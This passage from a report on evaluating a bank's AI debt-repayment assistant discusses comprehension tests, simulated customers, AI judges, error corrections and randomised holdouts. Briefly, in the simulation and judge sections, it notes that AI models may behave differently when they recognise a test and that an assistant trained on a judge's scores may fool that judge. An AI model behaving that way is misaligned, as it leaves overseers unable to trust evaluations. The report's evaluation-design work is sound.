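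A comprehension test checks the customer's understanding rather than the transcript. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* (2026), a review that included a survey of 38 firms, describes a small firm that phoned customers after a sale to ask about their monthly payments, the length of the term and what to do if they fell behind. The bank could ask its customers almost the same questions.

Few firms had evidence this direct. The FCA found that testing was often superficial, one-off or poorly documented. Several firms relied on sales figures or an absence of complaints, which the regulator said "does not provide reliable assurance" of customers' understanding. Some had not tested their communications on people with accessibility needs, other language requirements or lower financial capability.

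One firm tested all its new product communications on a sample of vulnerable customers and redrafted them until people recalled at least 80% of the key points. This is much better than most of what the review found, but a firm that keeps testing until it passes will sometimes pass by luck. Suppose each customer answers one question, and only 75% of customers would get it right. A test on 50 people has about a 26% chance of reaching 80%, and the chance of passing at least once in three rounds is about 60%, even if the redrafting doesn't help. The firm could guard against this by testing the final wording once more on new people.

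A smaller firm tested its arrears letters and renewal webpage every fortnight on three to five customers, choosing people with low digital confidence or English as a second language. Tests this small are good at finding common problems but often miss rarer ones. A group of five has a 92% chance of including at least one person who misreads a sentence if 40% of customers misread it, but only a 23% chance if 5% do. Five people are also too few to estimate what share of customers understand, because four correct answers out of five are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%.

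Better wording may also have a smaller effect than firms expect. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or AI-simplified texts on subjects including law and finance. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on questions about the texts. The bank would need roughly 1,600 customers in each group to detect an improvement of that size from 80%.

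Once a firm has tested a letter, it can send every customer the same words, but a chat assistant explains each plan afresh. As long as the assistant is in use, the bank has to keep testing whether customers understood the explanations they received.

### Software in place of test readers

One firm in the FCA's review of outcomes monitoring piloted an AI tool as a substitute for some customer testing. The tool read communications and produced a comprehension score, a risk matrix and suggested improvements. The firm ran it on a handful of communications it had already tested with people and reported a "high average match rate". The FCA listed this as good practice and suggested that smaller firms could use AI as an additional check alongside human review.

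The example proves very little about the tool's accuracy. The FCA gives neither the match rate nor the number of items. If there were five items and the tool matched the human result on all of them, its true match rate could still be as low as 55%. It is also unclear how many items were confusing. If people had found four out of five clear, a tool that called everything clear would have scored 80%. The items came from the awareness, purchase and onboarding stages, so the pilot did not cover messages to people in arrears, who may be reading under much more stress.

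Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran a much stronger test of the same idea. They built a simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people who had answered a survey in the Baltimore area. They recorded the simulated answers to 22 new questions before the public was asked them, so the model could not have memorised the results. When 1,161 residents answered the questions, ranking the questions by average answer gave roughly the same order for the residents as for the simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match).

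But the simulated people were too alike, with an average variance in their answers of 0.06, compared with 0.10 among real residents. This matters for a bank because its legal duty extends to the customers who differ most from the average. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a model playing someone with low literacy may correctly identify which chart tasks are harder, but is less likely to judge correctly how much harder they are. A tool of this kind could help the bank choose which of ten explanations to test first, but it could not measure what share of vulnerable customers would understand the one it ranked highest.

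### Mystery shopping

A mystery shopper contacts the firm as a customer would, follows a script and records what happens. Shoppers can test the whole journey, including the handover from software to staff, which reviewers can easily miss when different teams read different transcripts.

In *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?*, Stevens (2026) describes how the charity Money and Mental Health tested one bank's in-app chat. The charity's tester told the chatbot that they were struggling with their mental health and it was affecting their spending. The chatbot transferred them to a human adviser within about a minute. When the tester said they were not comfortable using the phone, the adviser moved the conversation to a specialist team in the same chat. The specialist dealt with the immediate financial risk first, then discussed ways to manage spending and where to find mental health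 support.

This shows that a chatbot can get a vulnerable person to the right team quickly, but not how often that happens. Stevens calls it one of the best examples of support she has seen, so it is unlikely to be typical. The charity had also worked with the bank for years under the accreditation programme that the article describes. Human advisers did most of what she praises. The chatbot's part was to recognise a plain statement about mental health, which is easier than noticing that "I can't face opening the post" might mean the same thing.

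If an assistant missed one disclosure in ten, it would have a 90% chance of passing a single mystery shop. The bank would need 29 shops for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. The shops should also vary in wording. Stevens suspects that the chatbot in the FCA's example of faster response times relied on keyword recognition or similar older techniques. A keyword system treats the same phrase the same way every time, but a language model may respond well to it one day and badly the next.

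### Simulated customers

A simulated customer is a language model that plays a customer to test a service. The bank might write a profile of a man with £1,400 a month, two other debts and a recent diagnosis that he will mention only if asked about his health. The model then chats with the assistant as this man, and the bank checks whether the resulting plan is affordable. The bank can run thousands of these chats before every update without putting a real customer at risk.

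The bank can also test the assistant on matched pairs, which are hard to find among real customers. For example, two simulated customers might have identical finances, but only one mentions depression. If the assistant sets them different payments, the mention of depression is the only systematic difference that could explain it. The bank would need to repeat each pair many times, because the assistant may also give different answers to identical customers.

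Simulated customers do not behave much like real ones, which is a weakness of testing with them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators complete the same 165 airline and retail customer service tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

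Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the simulators behaved differently from people. Only 1% of messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return". Simulators were also less likely to complain when something went wrong. More capable models were reliably more realistic only within OpenAI's GPT series. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, it resembled them less overall.

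These people were paid volunteers playing a part. A real customer afraid of losing her home is probably even less like a simulator than they were.

The gap between simulated and real customers is also wider for some groups than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. They then gave the tasks to real people. White speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average. Black speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time, and those in this group aged 55 and over 33.4%.

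The average hides errors even for Standard American English speakers. When the researchers compared success rates at each of six levels of difficulty, the simulated rate was off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for these speakers and 20.3 for the others. Some of this error would have occurred even with perfect simulators, because tasks picked for extreme results tend to give less extreme results when repeated. But that cannot explain the difference between the groups, who did tasks from the same set. The agent was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one may cope better with different dialects, but the bank would have to check this with its own customers.

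The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. A bank that switched simulators between two tests could easily mistake such a rise for an improvement in its assistant.

Simulated customers can match the success rate of real customers and still behave differently. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed tasks about as often as people did, and in a similar number of turns, but chose different products. The bank's simulated customers might likewise agree plans as often as real customers do, but accept payments that real customers would question.

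Simulation is therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If the assistant sets an unaffordable payment for a polite customer who volunteers all his debts, it will probably do the same to people who are less forthcoming. The bank learns much less if the assistant sets an affordable one, particularly since AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set to check the conclusions. The bank could then launch the assistant to a small number of real customers, perhaps under the FCA's supervised live testing.

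### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades conversations or documents in place of a human reviewer. The bank gives it a transcript and the questions a human reviewer would answer. It can grade every chat within minutes of the chat ending, so it is the only one of these methods that covers all 40,000.

On clear questions, good AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people and an AI judge whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, though on only 90 replies. In *ATOD* (2026), human auditors agreed with the judge on 94.0% of 2,880 judgements about service conversations. Agreement fell to 81.6% on whether the assistant's unprompted suggestions were beneficial, which is closer to what the bank wants to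 know. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge agreed with experts on empathy slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (median kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.58), and that the judge was more reliable than untrained online workers.

Only 27 of the 54 models that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested as judges reached human-level agreement. In 13 healthcare studies covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The result also depends on how researchers define agreement when experts differ. One of these judges agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

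Researchers often compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, but compare people with each other one at a time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this favours the judge, because the median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than any single person. He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others, and the best judges from three earlier studies fell below this human standard overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. The material was computer code and notes on it, so the bank should use the method of comparison but not the scores.

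A judge may also err consistently in one direction. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored customer experience about twice as high as people did. On the telecoms conversations, people's scores on two measures of safety events were three to six times as high as the judges'. The researchers work for Sprinklr, which sells customer service software, so they had no obvious reason to make automated grading look bad. A bank that relied on judges like these would think its customers were happier and safer than its own reviewers would.

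Irrelevant details can also change the judge's verdict. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for another software company, took 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts and changed details that should not have mattered, such as the agent's name or how often the agent said "please". Across 18 models, between 5.4% and 13.0% of yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Telling the judge about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4% of verdicts, and instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly. The bank should therefore hide from the judge which version of the assistant it is grading, because the label "new version" could be enough to raise the score.

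### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the bank's judge flags 12% of chats, or 4,800, as poor, meaning the assistant ignored something important about the customer's health or finances. The bank can't take 12% as the true rate, because some of the flagged chats are fine and the judge has missed some poor ones.

It needs to know two things about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly poor chats that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable chats that it correctly leaves alone. To estimate them, staff grade a sample of chats without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 95%. The flagged chats are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

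flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65, or 10.8%.

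| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly poor | 3,015 | 1,292 | 4,307 |
| Acceptable | 1,785 | 33,908 | 35,693 |
| Total | 4,800 | 35,200 | 40,000 |

The corrected total is close to 4,800 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. More than a third of the flagged chats are acceptable, and nearly 1,300 poor ones have passed. This judge would agree with staff on 92% of chats, but a judge that passed every chat would agree on 89%, because most chats are acceptable. The bank should ask for sensitivity and specificity whenever a supplier quotes an agreement rate.

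Sensitivity may be lower for vulnerable customers, who might hint at a problem instead of stating it. If the judge catches only 50% of their poor chats, the same 12% flagged rate means a true rate of 0.07 / 0.45, or 15.6%, which is 622 of the 4,000 vulnerable customers. If the bank used the general sensitivity of 70%, it would estimate 431 and conclude that vulnerable customers were treated no worse than anyone else. Staff would have to read about 640 of this group's transcripts to find 100 poor chats from which to estimate its sensitivity. A general sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 vulnerable customers.

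The correction also makes the estimate less certain. If staff grade 100 poor chats and 100 acceptable ones, the method in Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 16%. Most of this uncertainty comes from specificity, since a small error in the false alarm rate applies to nearly 36,000 acceptable chats. If staff grade 900 acceptable chats and 100 poor ones, the interval narrows to between 8% and 13%.

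But staff would have to read about 1,000 random chats to find that mixture, and could then just count the poor ones. That would give an interval from about 9% to 13%, slightly narrower than the judge's. In a set of chatbot comparisons, Lee and colleagues also found that human grading alone was more precise than using any of seven judges with the same number of human labels. At this level of accuracy, the judge adds little to a one-off estimate of the overall rate. It is more useful for finding individual chats for staff to put right, and for tracking the rate each month without 1,000 new human grades.

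### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference gets more from the same human grades by combining them with the judge's verdicts on every chat. In its simplest form:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all chats + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 12% of all chats. Staff read 1,000 random chats and find 115 poor ones, while the judge flags 130 of the same 1,000. The judge has overcounted by 1.5 percentage points, so the bank subtracts this from 12% and estimates that 10.5% of all chats are poor. The human grades alone would have given 11.5%. The combined estimate is lower because the judge flagged 13% of the sample but only 12% of all chats, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more than its share of poor ones.

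This judge improves precision modestly, by about as much as having staff read 200 more chats. A more accurate judge would save more work. The human sample must also be recent. Suppose the true rate rises from 10.8% to 20% and the judge now flags 18% of chats. If the bank reuses an old sample in which the judge overcounted by 1.2 points, it will subtract 1.2 from 18 and report 16.8%. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity formula avoids this error, provided the judge still makes the same mistakes on the same kinds of chat. In this example, the formula gives (0.18 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 20%.

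That condition may fail when the assistant changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose a new version of the assistant is no better but apologises more warmly, which reduces the judge's sensitivity from 70% to 50%. The flagged rate would drop from 12% to 9.8%, and under the bank's old correction the corrected rate would fall from 10.8% to 7.5%. Such a drop in sensitivity is more likely if the developer has trained the assistant on the judge's own scores. The bank should have staff grade a new sample after every significant update, and compare versions only after estimating the judge's error rates on each.

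### From a good conversation to a good outcome

Even a perfect judge would grade only the conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared an automatic check of whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's records with the opinions of the people playing customers. Of the conversations that passed the check, people considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, and of those that failed it, they considered 71% successful. Neither the check nor these opinions would show whether the customer was still content with the result a year later.

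The bank can find out how closely its grades relate to outcomes by following the plans from graded chats to month 12. Suppose 30% of the plans from the 4,307 poor chats fail. That accounts for about 1,300 of the 8,000 failures. The other 6,700 come from chats that a careful reviewer would have passed, where 18.8% of plans fail. If the bank fixed every poor chat, and those plans then failed at the same rate as the rest, it would prevent about 480 failures a year and lower the overall failure rate from 20% to 18.8%.

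The remaining failures may be due to lost jobs and rising rents, or to a fault that reviewers can't see in the chats. For instance, the assistant may follow the bank's affordability formula correctly when the formula allows too little for food. Reviewers would then give every chat a good grade, even though the plans were too expensive.

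## Randomised comparisons

Suppose some of the bank's customers still agree plans with staff by phone, and 30% of those plans fail, compared with 20% of the assistant's. The difference may exist because customers who chose to phone were in deeper trouble, and their plans would have failed more often whoever arranged them. The bank can rule out this explanation by deciding at random which customers deal with the assistant and which deal with staff.

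### Why random assignment shows cause

Each customer has two possible results. Let Y(1) be the result with the assistant and Y(0) the result with staff, where 1 means the plan fails and 0 means it lasts. The assistant's effect on that customer is Y(1) − Y(0), which the bank can never observe because each customer gets only one of the services. It can, however, estimate the average treatment effect (ATE):

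ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

When customers choose their own service, the gap between the two failure rates has two parts:

observed gap = average effect on those who used the assistant + gap that would have existed anyway

In the example, the observed gap is 20% − 30% = −10 points. If 18% of the chat users' plans would have failed with staff, the assistant raised their failure rate by 2 points, and the remaining −12 points reflect differences between the people who chat and the people who phone.

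Random assignment makes the second part zero on average, because a random draw does not depend on anyone's job, rent or health. This holds even for things the bank has not recorded, which standardisation cannot adjust for. The difference in failure rates then estimates the ATE, and its confidence interval allows for chance differences between the groups. According to the FCA's *When and how we use field trials* (2018), such trials are the best way to estimate causation, although they usually take months or years.

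The ATE is still an average. If the assistant prevents seven failures in every 100 plans and causes two others, the ATE is −5 percentage points, and the trial will not show which two customers the assistant harmed.

### A holdout for the repayment assistant

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of customers kept on the comparator so that the firm can compare results. Suppose the bank keeps 10% of the 40,000 customers with human staff. It can then compare 4,000 customers with 36,000, but among vulnerable customers it has only 400 to compare with 3,600. The formula for the smallest detectable difference gives these results for one year's plans:

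| Share kept with staff | Detectable difference, all customers | Detectable difference, vulnerable customers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 points | 8.1 points |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 25% | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.1 points | 3.5 points |

Suppose the bank chooses 10% and gets these failure rates after following every plan for 12 months:

| | Assistant | Staff | Assistant's effect (95% confidence interval) |
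|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 7,200 of 36,000 (20%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) | −5 points (−6.4 to −3.6) |
| Vulnerable customers | 882 of 3,600 (24.5%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | +2.5 points (−1.8 to +6.8) |

The bank would have strong evidence that the assistant reduces failures overall. For vulnerable customers, the results are compatible with a small benefit or a serious harm, so the bank would be wrong to report that the assistant serves them as well as staff do.

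The bank could keep half of its vulnerable customers with staff and only 10% of the others. This would reduce the detectable difference for vulnerable customers to 3.5 points. To estimate the overall effect, the bank would have to calculate the effect in each group, then weight the effect for vulnerable customers at 10% and the effect for the others at 90%.

### The comparator

"Human staff" could mean specialists who spend 40 minutes with each customer or call centre staff who have ten. The bank should compare the assistant with the service it would provide if it withdrew the assistant.

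It must also decide which part of the service to vary. In *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, a registered trial with 7,839 borrowers, the same team makes the calls in both groups, and the groups differ only in who decides on the calls. Any difference in repayment should therefore come from those decisions and not from how the caller sounds. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which only some customer service staff received suggestions from an AI assistant. That design can show whether AI helps staff, but not what happens when it replaces them.

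Showing that an AI service matches its comparator also doesn't prove that it benefits customers, because the comparator itself may not benefit them. For example, *Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a year-long coaching programme that had no significant effect on clients' credit scores or on their debts with collection agencies.

### Whom to assign and whom to count

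A firm can assign customers, households or members of staff. Alibaba assigned 5,940 staff, who handled about 2.56 million chats in four weeks. Chats handled by the same person tend to have similar results, so they carry less information than the same number of independent chats. To allow for this, researchers divide the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of chats per person, about 431, and ρ is the correlation between the results of chats that the same person handled. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 5.3, and the trial would be about as informative as one with 480,000 independent chats.

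The firm should count everyone it assigned. Suppose the bank randomly sends 5,000 people in arrears to each service:

| | Assistant | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Customers assigned | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Agreed a plan | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Plan failed | 800 (20%) | 990 (22%) |
| Plan kept | 3,200 | 3,510 |

The assistant has the lower failure rate, but 310 fewer of its customers end up with a plan that lasts. The holdout results above count only customers with plans. Random assignment made the two groups of 5,000 alike, but not the smaller groups who agreed plans, so the comparison is fair only if both services agree plans with the same kinds of people.

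For the same reason, customers who start with the assistant and then ask for a person should stay in the assistant's group. Moving them would leave the assistant with the easier cases. Statisticians call this rule intention-to-treat.

### AI and human debt collectors

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to the bank's case. It took place at a large online lender in China that uses both AI and people to phone borrowers who miss payments. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. People handled half of these cases throughout. In the other half, AI made the calls from day 2 to day 5, and people took over on day 6. The study followed 147,424 cases for a year.

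| Days overdue | Share of overdue amount collected, AI then people | Share collected, people only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 points |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 points |

The length of follow-up changes the conclusion. On day 5 the AI looks far worse, but most of the gap disappears soon after people take over. A small but statistically significant gap remains a year later.

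Borrowers the AI had called were also more likely to miss later payments. They missed the next one 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the others, and the gap was still 1.3 percentage points at the twelfth payment. Choi and colleagues suggest that contact with AI alienated borrowers from the company. As evidence, they report that borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person also paid less at first, but caught up within days. Even those calls, however, were much more effective than the AI's. Borrowers who fell behind again stayed in their original group, so the later missed payments may partly reflect further AI calls.

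The AI is now out of date. These cases began before December 2022. The software sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from scripts in an obviously synthetic voice. A current language model could be much better at persuading people to pay.

The bigger problem for a firm subject to the Consumer Duty is that the trial measured money collected, which is an outcome for the lender, and does not show how borrowers found the money. The AI sometimes told people who couldn't pay to borrow from family or friends. Until April 2022, staff also pressured borrowers by calling their "emergency contacts", such as parents and colleagues. By day 4, the share of calls made to these contacts was 19 percentage points higher for staff than for the AI. After the company stopped such calls in the first days, the AI's shortfall on day 4 was 9.4 points, compared with 13.3 before. Some of the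 human callers' apparent advantage may therefore have come from treatment that a UK bank would struggle to defend.

### Fewer minimum payments, the same debt

An older experiment, which did not involve AI, shows how an early measure can improve while the result that matters does not. UK cardholders can set up an automatic payment of the full balance, a fixed amount or only the minimum due. Paying only the minimum clears the debt very slowly, and the FCA was considering whether to make that option less prominent. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues tested this in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (2024), using 40,708 cards that a large lender issued in 2017. A random half of customers saw all three options when they signed up for automatic payments, and the rest did not see the minimum option.

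| Measure | Customers who saw all three options | Effect of hiding the minimum option |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up to pay the minimum automatically | 36.9% | −27.3 points |
| Paid only the minimum, after about six months | 30.1% | −7.1 points |
| Missed a payment, after about six months | 3.7% | +0.4 points |
| Average card debt, after about six months | £1,963 | +£4 (−£30 to +£38) |

The researchers would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5%, or £88 on the average balance, based on the change in sign-ups alone. The confidence interval rules out a fall that large. Many customers had chosen fixed payments barely above the minimum, some had not set up automatic payments at all, and others had cut their extra manual payments. Of the 3,753 cardholders whose bank accounts the researchers could see, about half had run down their available cash to roughly zero at some point in the 90 days before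 they opened the card, so they had little money to pay more.

Guttman-Kenney and colleagues registered ten main outcomes before they analysed the data. A firm that doesn't register its outcomes in advance can measure many things and report only those that improved. Because they tested ten outcomes, the researchers required a p-value below 0.5%, the same threshold a Bonferroni correction would give.

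That threshold also made harm harder to detect. The rise in missed payments after six months had a p-value of 4%, so it did not count as significant. The increase was clear when the researchers combined all the months. A bank could reasonably set a strict threshold for claiming a benefit and a looser one for investigating harm, provided it chooses both in advance. It should also write down its main outcome, the groups it will compare and the length of follow-up. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, generally sets out such decisions in a research protocol, which it tries to register publicly where appropriate.

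The team had to correct for a fault in the lender's software, which assigned 526 more customers to one group than to the other. With random assignment, a gap that large would occur about once in 100 trials. The bank can run the same check on its holdout. If each of 40,000 customers has a 10% chance of being held out, the holdout should nearly always contain between 3,880 and 4,120 people.

### When to stop

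A second lender stopped its part of the autopay trial after one week because it was worried about the large effect on sign-ups. By then only 1,531 cards had entered the trial, too few to show whether debt had changed. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues write that they would not have started with this lender if they had known it would stop.

Stopping early for good news is also risky, because repeated looks at the data make a false finding more likely. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a rule in 1979 that keeps the overall chance at 5% by demanding much stronger evidence at first:

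| Share of results available | Stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 4.3% |

Trials that stop early still tend to overstate the effect, because an estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to cross the threshold.

The bank also has to wait for its main outcome. If it assigns customers throughout one year, it will have 12-month results for the first quarter of them in month 15, and for all of them in month 24. Until then it has only data on early payments, which are more useful as a warning than as proof of success. The bank could suspend the assistant after a sharp rise in early missed payments, or after a single serious failure such as ignoring a customer who mentions suicide.

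### Overdraft alerts

The FCA's research on overdraft alerts is also older and not about AI, and only part of it was randomised. *Sending out an SMS* (Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) studied two banks that had automatically enrolled customers in text alerts, and estimated that the alerts cut charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items by 21% to 25%. The banks had not assigned customers at random, so other differences could have affected the estimate.

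*Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) then reported randomised trials with over a million customers of two banks. Alerts that gave customers until a cut-off time to transfer money reduced unarranged overdraft and unpaid item charges by 13% for people with an arranged overdraft and 18% for those without one. These savings averaged only 36p and 46p a month, so the trial needed tens of thousands of people in each group to detect them. Alerts about using an arranged overdraft reduced the same charges by 3% to 8%. The researchers found no convincing evidence that low-balance warnings reduced charges.

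Customers broadly supported all the alerts, including those with no detectable effect on charges, so a bank that had relied on a survey would probably have kept them all.

The randomised comparison of the cut-off alerts lasted only two months, because the alerts became compulsory in February 2018 and the bank had to enrol its control group (the customers who had not received them). The researchers had planned for this by making the control group larger. The other trials ran for five months. In a later journal article with the same short title, *Sending out an SMS*, Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) put the reductions at 17% to 19% for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items, and 4% to 8% for arranged overdrafts. They could not rule out worthwhile benefits from early warnings.

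### Recent trials of AI services

More recent trials have tested newer AI, but they tend to measure customers' choices or opinions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to invest a hypothetical pension balance, then gave them either cautious or aggressive AI recommendations. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. This changed their risk and expected return, but had no detectable effect on return relative to risk. The trial shows that AI advice influences people, but not that it makes them better off, because all participants received AI advice and the pension balance was hypothetical.

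*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined recommendations from GPT-5.2 and found that following them would lead to larger savings buffers and wider investment in diversified share funds. These are calculated effects of following the advice, and people may follow only part of it.

In customer service, *Generative AI in Action* and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) both describe large randomised trials at Alibaba. In the trial of AI suggestions, customers rated only about 15% of chats. Alibaba gave the assistant to all staff the day after that trial ended, which left no control group for studying longer-term effects.

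Better measures are possible. *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*, a registered trial, randomly assigns about 70 university course sections and will use credit records to track consenting students' debts and missed payments. Outside finance, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial with 1,964 participants in which a random group of Mexican women received access to an AI mental health app. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The trial also tested for harm and found no evidence of it. The bank's trial would need a similar design, with debts and missed essentials as its outcomes.

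### Objections to experimenting on customers

**A holdout may withhold a better service.** If 25% of plans fail with staff and 20% with the assistant, keeping 4,000 people with staff for a year leads to 200 extra failures. But the bank does not know this at the start, because its records would show a 20% failure rate whether the assistant was better or worse than staff. Once the bank has a clear answer, the objection becomes much stronger, and the bank should shrink or end the holdout. The FCA suggests a staggered roll-out where a trial is not feasible. If the bank chose the order at random, it could compare the groups until everyone had the new service, but it would have less time to compare long-term results.

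**The assistant may be worse.** That risk exists in any launch, and a trial can limit it to fewer people. The bank can start with a small group, let anyone transfer to a person and set a low threshold for stopping the trial. Excluding all vulnerable customers would protect them during the trial, but the bank would then have no experimental evidence about them when it launched the assistant to everyone.

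People in field trials usually don't know they are taking part, because knowing could change how they behave. This makes independent review more important. The FCA's review of the overdraft trials considered customers' rights, welfare and dignity. Before the autopay trial, the researchers also tested the new screen with consumers and consulted consumer organisations. The lenders reported no complaints about it.

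**It is unsettled whether the Consumer Duty allows a bank to randomly assign customers to different services.** The rules require a bank to monitor differences between groups and act on poor outcomes, but not to give everyone an identical service. Random assignment also does not disadvantage people because of their age or health. But the bank must avoid foreseeable harm, so it could not assign people to a service it already had good reason to think was worse. If the holdout begins to show that one group is doing worse, the Duty arguably requires the bank to act. The FCA's own trials of overdraft alerts and autopay show that the regulator accepted random assignment in principle, but they took place before the Duty and do not settle how it applies.

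**One group can affect the other.** In the overdraft trials, Adams and colleagues gave joint account holders the same treatment so that one partner's alerts would not influence a partner in the control group. The bank should do the same with joint borrowers. Workload is harder to control. If staff handle only 4,000 customers in the holdout instead of 40,000, they may have more time for each one, and human service will then look better than it would be at full scale. The bank should keep the number of customers per employee realistic.

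A customer might also keep up with the bank's plan by missing a payment to another lender. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues checked for this by using credit files to follow all of each customer's credit cards.

**The results apply only to the model version tested.** The Chinese lender upgraded its AI five times during the debt-collection study and, at each upgrade, randomly split cases between the old and new versions. By day 5, one later version had collected 3 points more than the earliest version in the study. After people took over on day 6, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because the better AI had left them harder cases.

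The bank could also test each new version against the old one, but each comparison would include fewer customers. If it updates the assistant every three months and keeps a permanent 10% holdout, each version serves about 9,000 customers while staff serve the 1,000 in the holdout. The bank could then detect a difference from staff of about 3.7 points for a single version, compared with 1.9 points over the whole year. The full-year comparison would show whether customers did better under the bank's policy of using and regularly updating the assistant, but it could miss one harmful version among three good ones.

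## Estimating the alternative without an experiment

A bank that has already moved every customer to its assistant has no customers left for a control group. A regulator that changes a rule for a whole market can't easily keep part of the market on the old rule. Both can still estimate what would have happened otherwise. But without random assignment to make the groups alike, each estimate depends on an assumption about how the groups differ, which the data can rarely confirm.

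### Paired profiles

In a paired-profile test, a researcher submits applications that differ in one attribute and compares the decisions. The test assumes that nothing else relevant differs, including anything the firm's system looks up because of that attribute. If only the name changes and the price consistently changes with it, the name is almost certainly the cause.

Citizens Advice published the best-known British example in March 2022. In summer 2021, the consultancy Europe Economics carried out 649 mystery shops for car insurance, using six invented customers and eight postcodes but keeping most details, such as job and claims history, the same. Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market* reports that quotes did not differ significantly by customer name but did differ by area. Where more than half of residents were people of colour, quotes were at least £280 a year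 higher than in largely white areas. Citizens Advice called this an "ethnicity penalty", although everyone in those postcodes faced the higher prices.

The result for names is good evidence that insurers were not charging much more for particular names. The result for areas is harder to interpret, because a new postcode changes both the ethnic mix of the neighbours and the risk of theft or a crash. Citizens Advice found that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the difference. But eight postcodes are too few to separate these influences. A model with those four factors and ethnic mix would have only two degrees of freedom left, and more quotes from the same eight postcodes would not help.

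The charity's figures from its debt clients lacked data on claims. *Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) found that people of colour paid about £250 a year more than white people of similar age, gender and income, but its model explained only about 20% of the variation in costs.

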